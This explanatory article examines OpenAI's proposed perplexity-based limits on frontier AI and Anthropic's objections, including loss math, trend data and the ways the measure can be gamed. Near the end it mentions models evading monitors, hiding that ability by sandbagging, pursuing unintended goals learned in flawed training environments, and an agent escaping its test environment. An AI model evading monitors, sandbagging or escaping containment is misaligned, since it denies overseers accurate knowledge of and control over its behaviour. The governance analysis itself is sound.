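The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman argued that the rules must be shared, or a cautious company would fall behind. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control of the future.

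The proposal connects the duty to the danger better than any AGI definition does. If the worry is that people will lose control of AI, it makes sense to stop until they can monitor it. But as Constantin points out, OpenAI did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it or what would happen to those that didn't. Downes calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That fairly describes its current effect, although OpenAI did suggest a measurement.

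### Perplexity as a yardstick

The suggested measurement is perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. It comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Testers then show the model new text and calculate its average loss:

Loss = −(1/N) Σ ln p(s_i | s_1, …, s_(i−1))

Perplexity = e^loss

Here N is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model gave to the correct token s_i after seeing the earlier ones. Lower loss and perplexity are better. If a model always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter, its loss is about 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, which matches the uncertainty of a choice among four equally likely tokens.

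Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the case for this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), a week before Altman and Brockman's post. He believes that most of a modern AI system's intelligence comes from learning to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of data, and that most other methods harness that intelligence for particular uses. He proposed that developers agree on common limits based on perplexity "and other measurements." They would promise not to cross a limit until they understood their models better and had better tools to monitor them (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

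OpenAI also published the log-perplexity, another name for the loss, of 13 of its models. It fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for the newest models. If these are natural logarithms per token, the typical probability of the correct token rose from about 37% to about 45%. That looks small for such a large improvement in ability, so a limit would need to be precise to the second or third decimal place.

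A limit on perplexity has an advantage over a limit on training compute because it would cover more efficient pretraining methods, which reach lower perplexity with the same compute. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who considers perplexity a much better basis than compute for this reason. METR's Ajeya Cotra also called it a natural measure for many possible limits.

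Pretraining loss can also give early warning. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If regulators set limits 0.05 apart, developers would take more than two years to go from one to the next at the old rate. At the new rate they would take less than four months, which leaves little time to develop better monitoring. Mowshowitz doubts the philosopher Toby Ord's suspicion that the measurements themselves may explain the shape of the loss graph, but OpenAI acknowledges that it tested the models on a small amount of text.

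However, perplexity does not fit Altman and Brockman's first principle, which is to limit AI relative to people. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and its scale has no human level, so someone would still have to decide which score is "too far" above human ability.

### What Kaplan thinks perplexity misses

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic responded on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomes OpenAI's data, publishes Anthropic's own loss curve and offers to work on shared measures. But he objects that pretraining loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practice tasks such as solving science problems and writing code.

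OpenAI's older models show how much this matters. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives their losses and their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz finds the same problem over a longer period, since OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Hendrycks and colleagues' ten-ability score more than doubled between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but a trigger based on perplexity would hardly have registered the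 difference.

In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that most planned rules for leading models assumed that progress came from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to other methods. Pretraining then began to improve quickly again in 2026, so a rule that measured only one stage of training would have been a poor guide in one of these periods.

Kaplan also thinks perplexity is easy to game. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports his argument that a developer could, at almost no cost, change its training so that a model's loss gets worse but its capabilities don't. For example, a company might leave some code out of pretraining and teach it at a later stage, and a limit on the pretrained model would miss the later improvement.

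Companies' scores are hard to compare even if everyone is honest. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, points out that the score depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 250, but one divides it into 250 tokens and the other into 200. Their losses per token are 1.00 and 1.25. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would solve this problem. Companies would also need to use the same test text and keep it out of every model's training data. OpenAI used text from its own codebase, which it is unlikely to share with competitors.

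A limit on pretraining could make AI less safe. Kaplan expects companies to respond by doing more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to make models pursue goals people did not intend. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has found evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

A perplexity limit might not slow progress much either. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compares open-weight models that have the same perplexity. Their capability scores still rose over time, about half as fast (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) as those of the best open-weight models. If this holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov is unsure about, a perplexity limit could at most roughly halve the rate of progress. The slowdown could be smaller, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining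 would put more effort into other methods.

Kaplan proposes tracking pretraining loss along with a model's abilities after all its training, its ability to evade monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Faisal reports that he would also put outside auditors inside the companies. Testing whether a model can evade monitors is the most useful addition because it directly measures something that OpenAI's limits are supposed to prevent, though a model could still hide this ability by sandbagging. Auditors would need to be able to publish their findings, which METR could not do freely at Anthropic.

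Kaplan connects these measures to a proposal from Anthropic's Dario Amodei that companies wait a set number of days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for AI research. This rule would apply before release, when the model could first speed up the development of its successor. The rule would still need a test for which models advance the frontier.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has proposed a specific number for its limits, but both have already slowed down. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from its test environment. In late November, according to Faisal, Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model by six weeks because of concerns about self-improvement.
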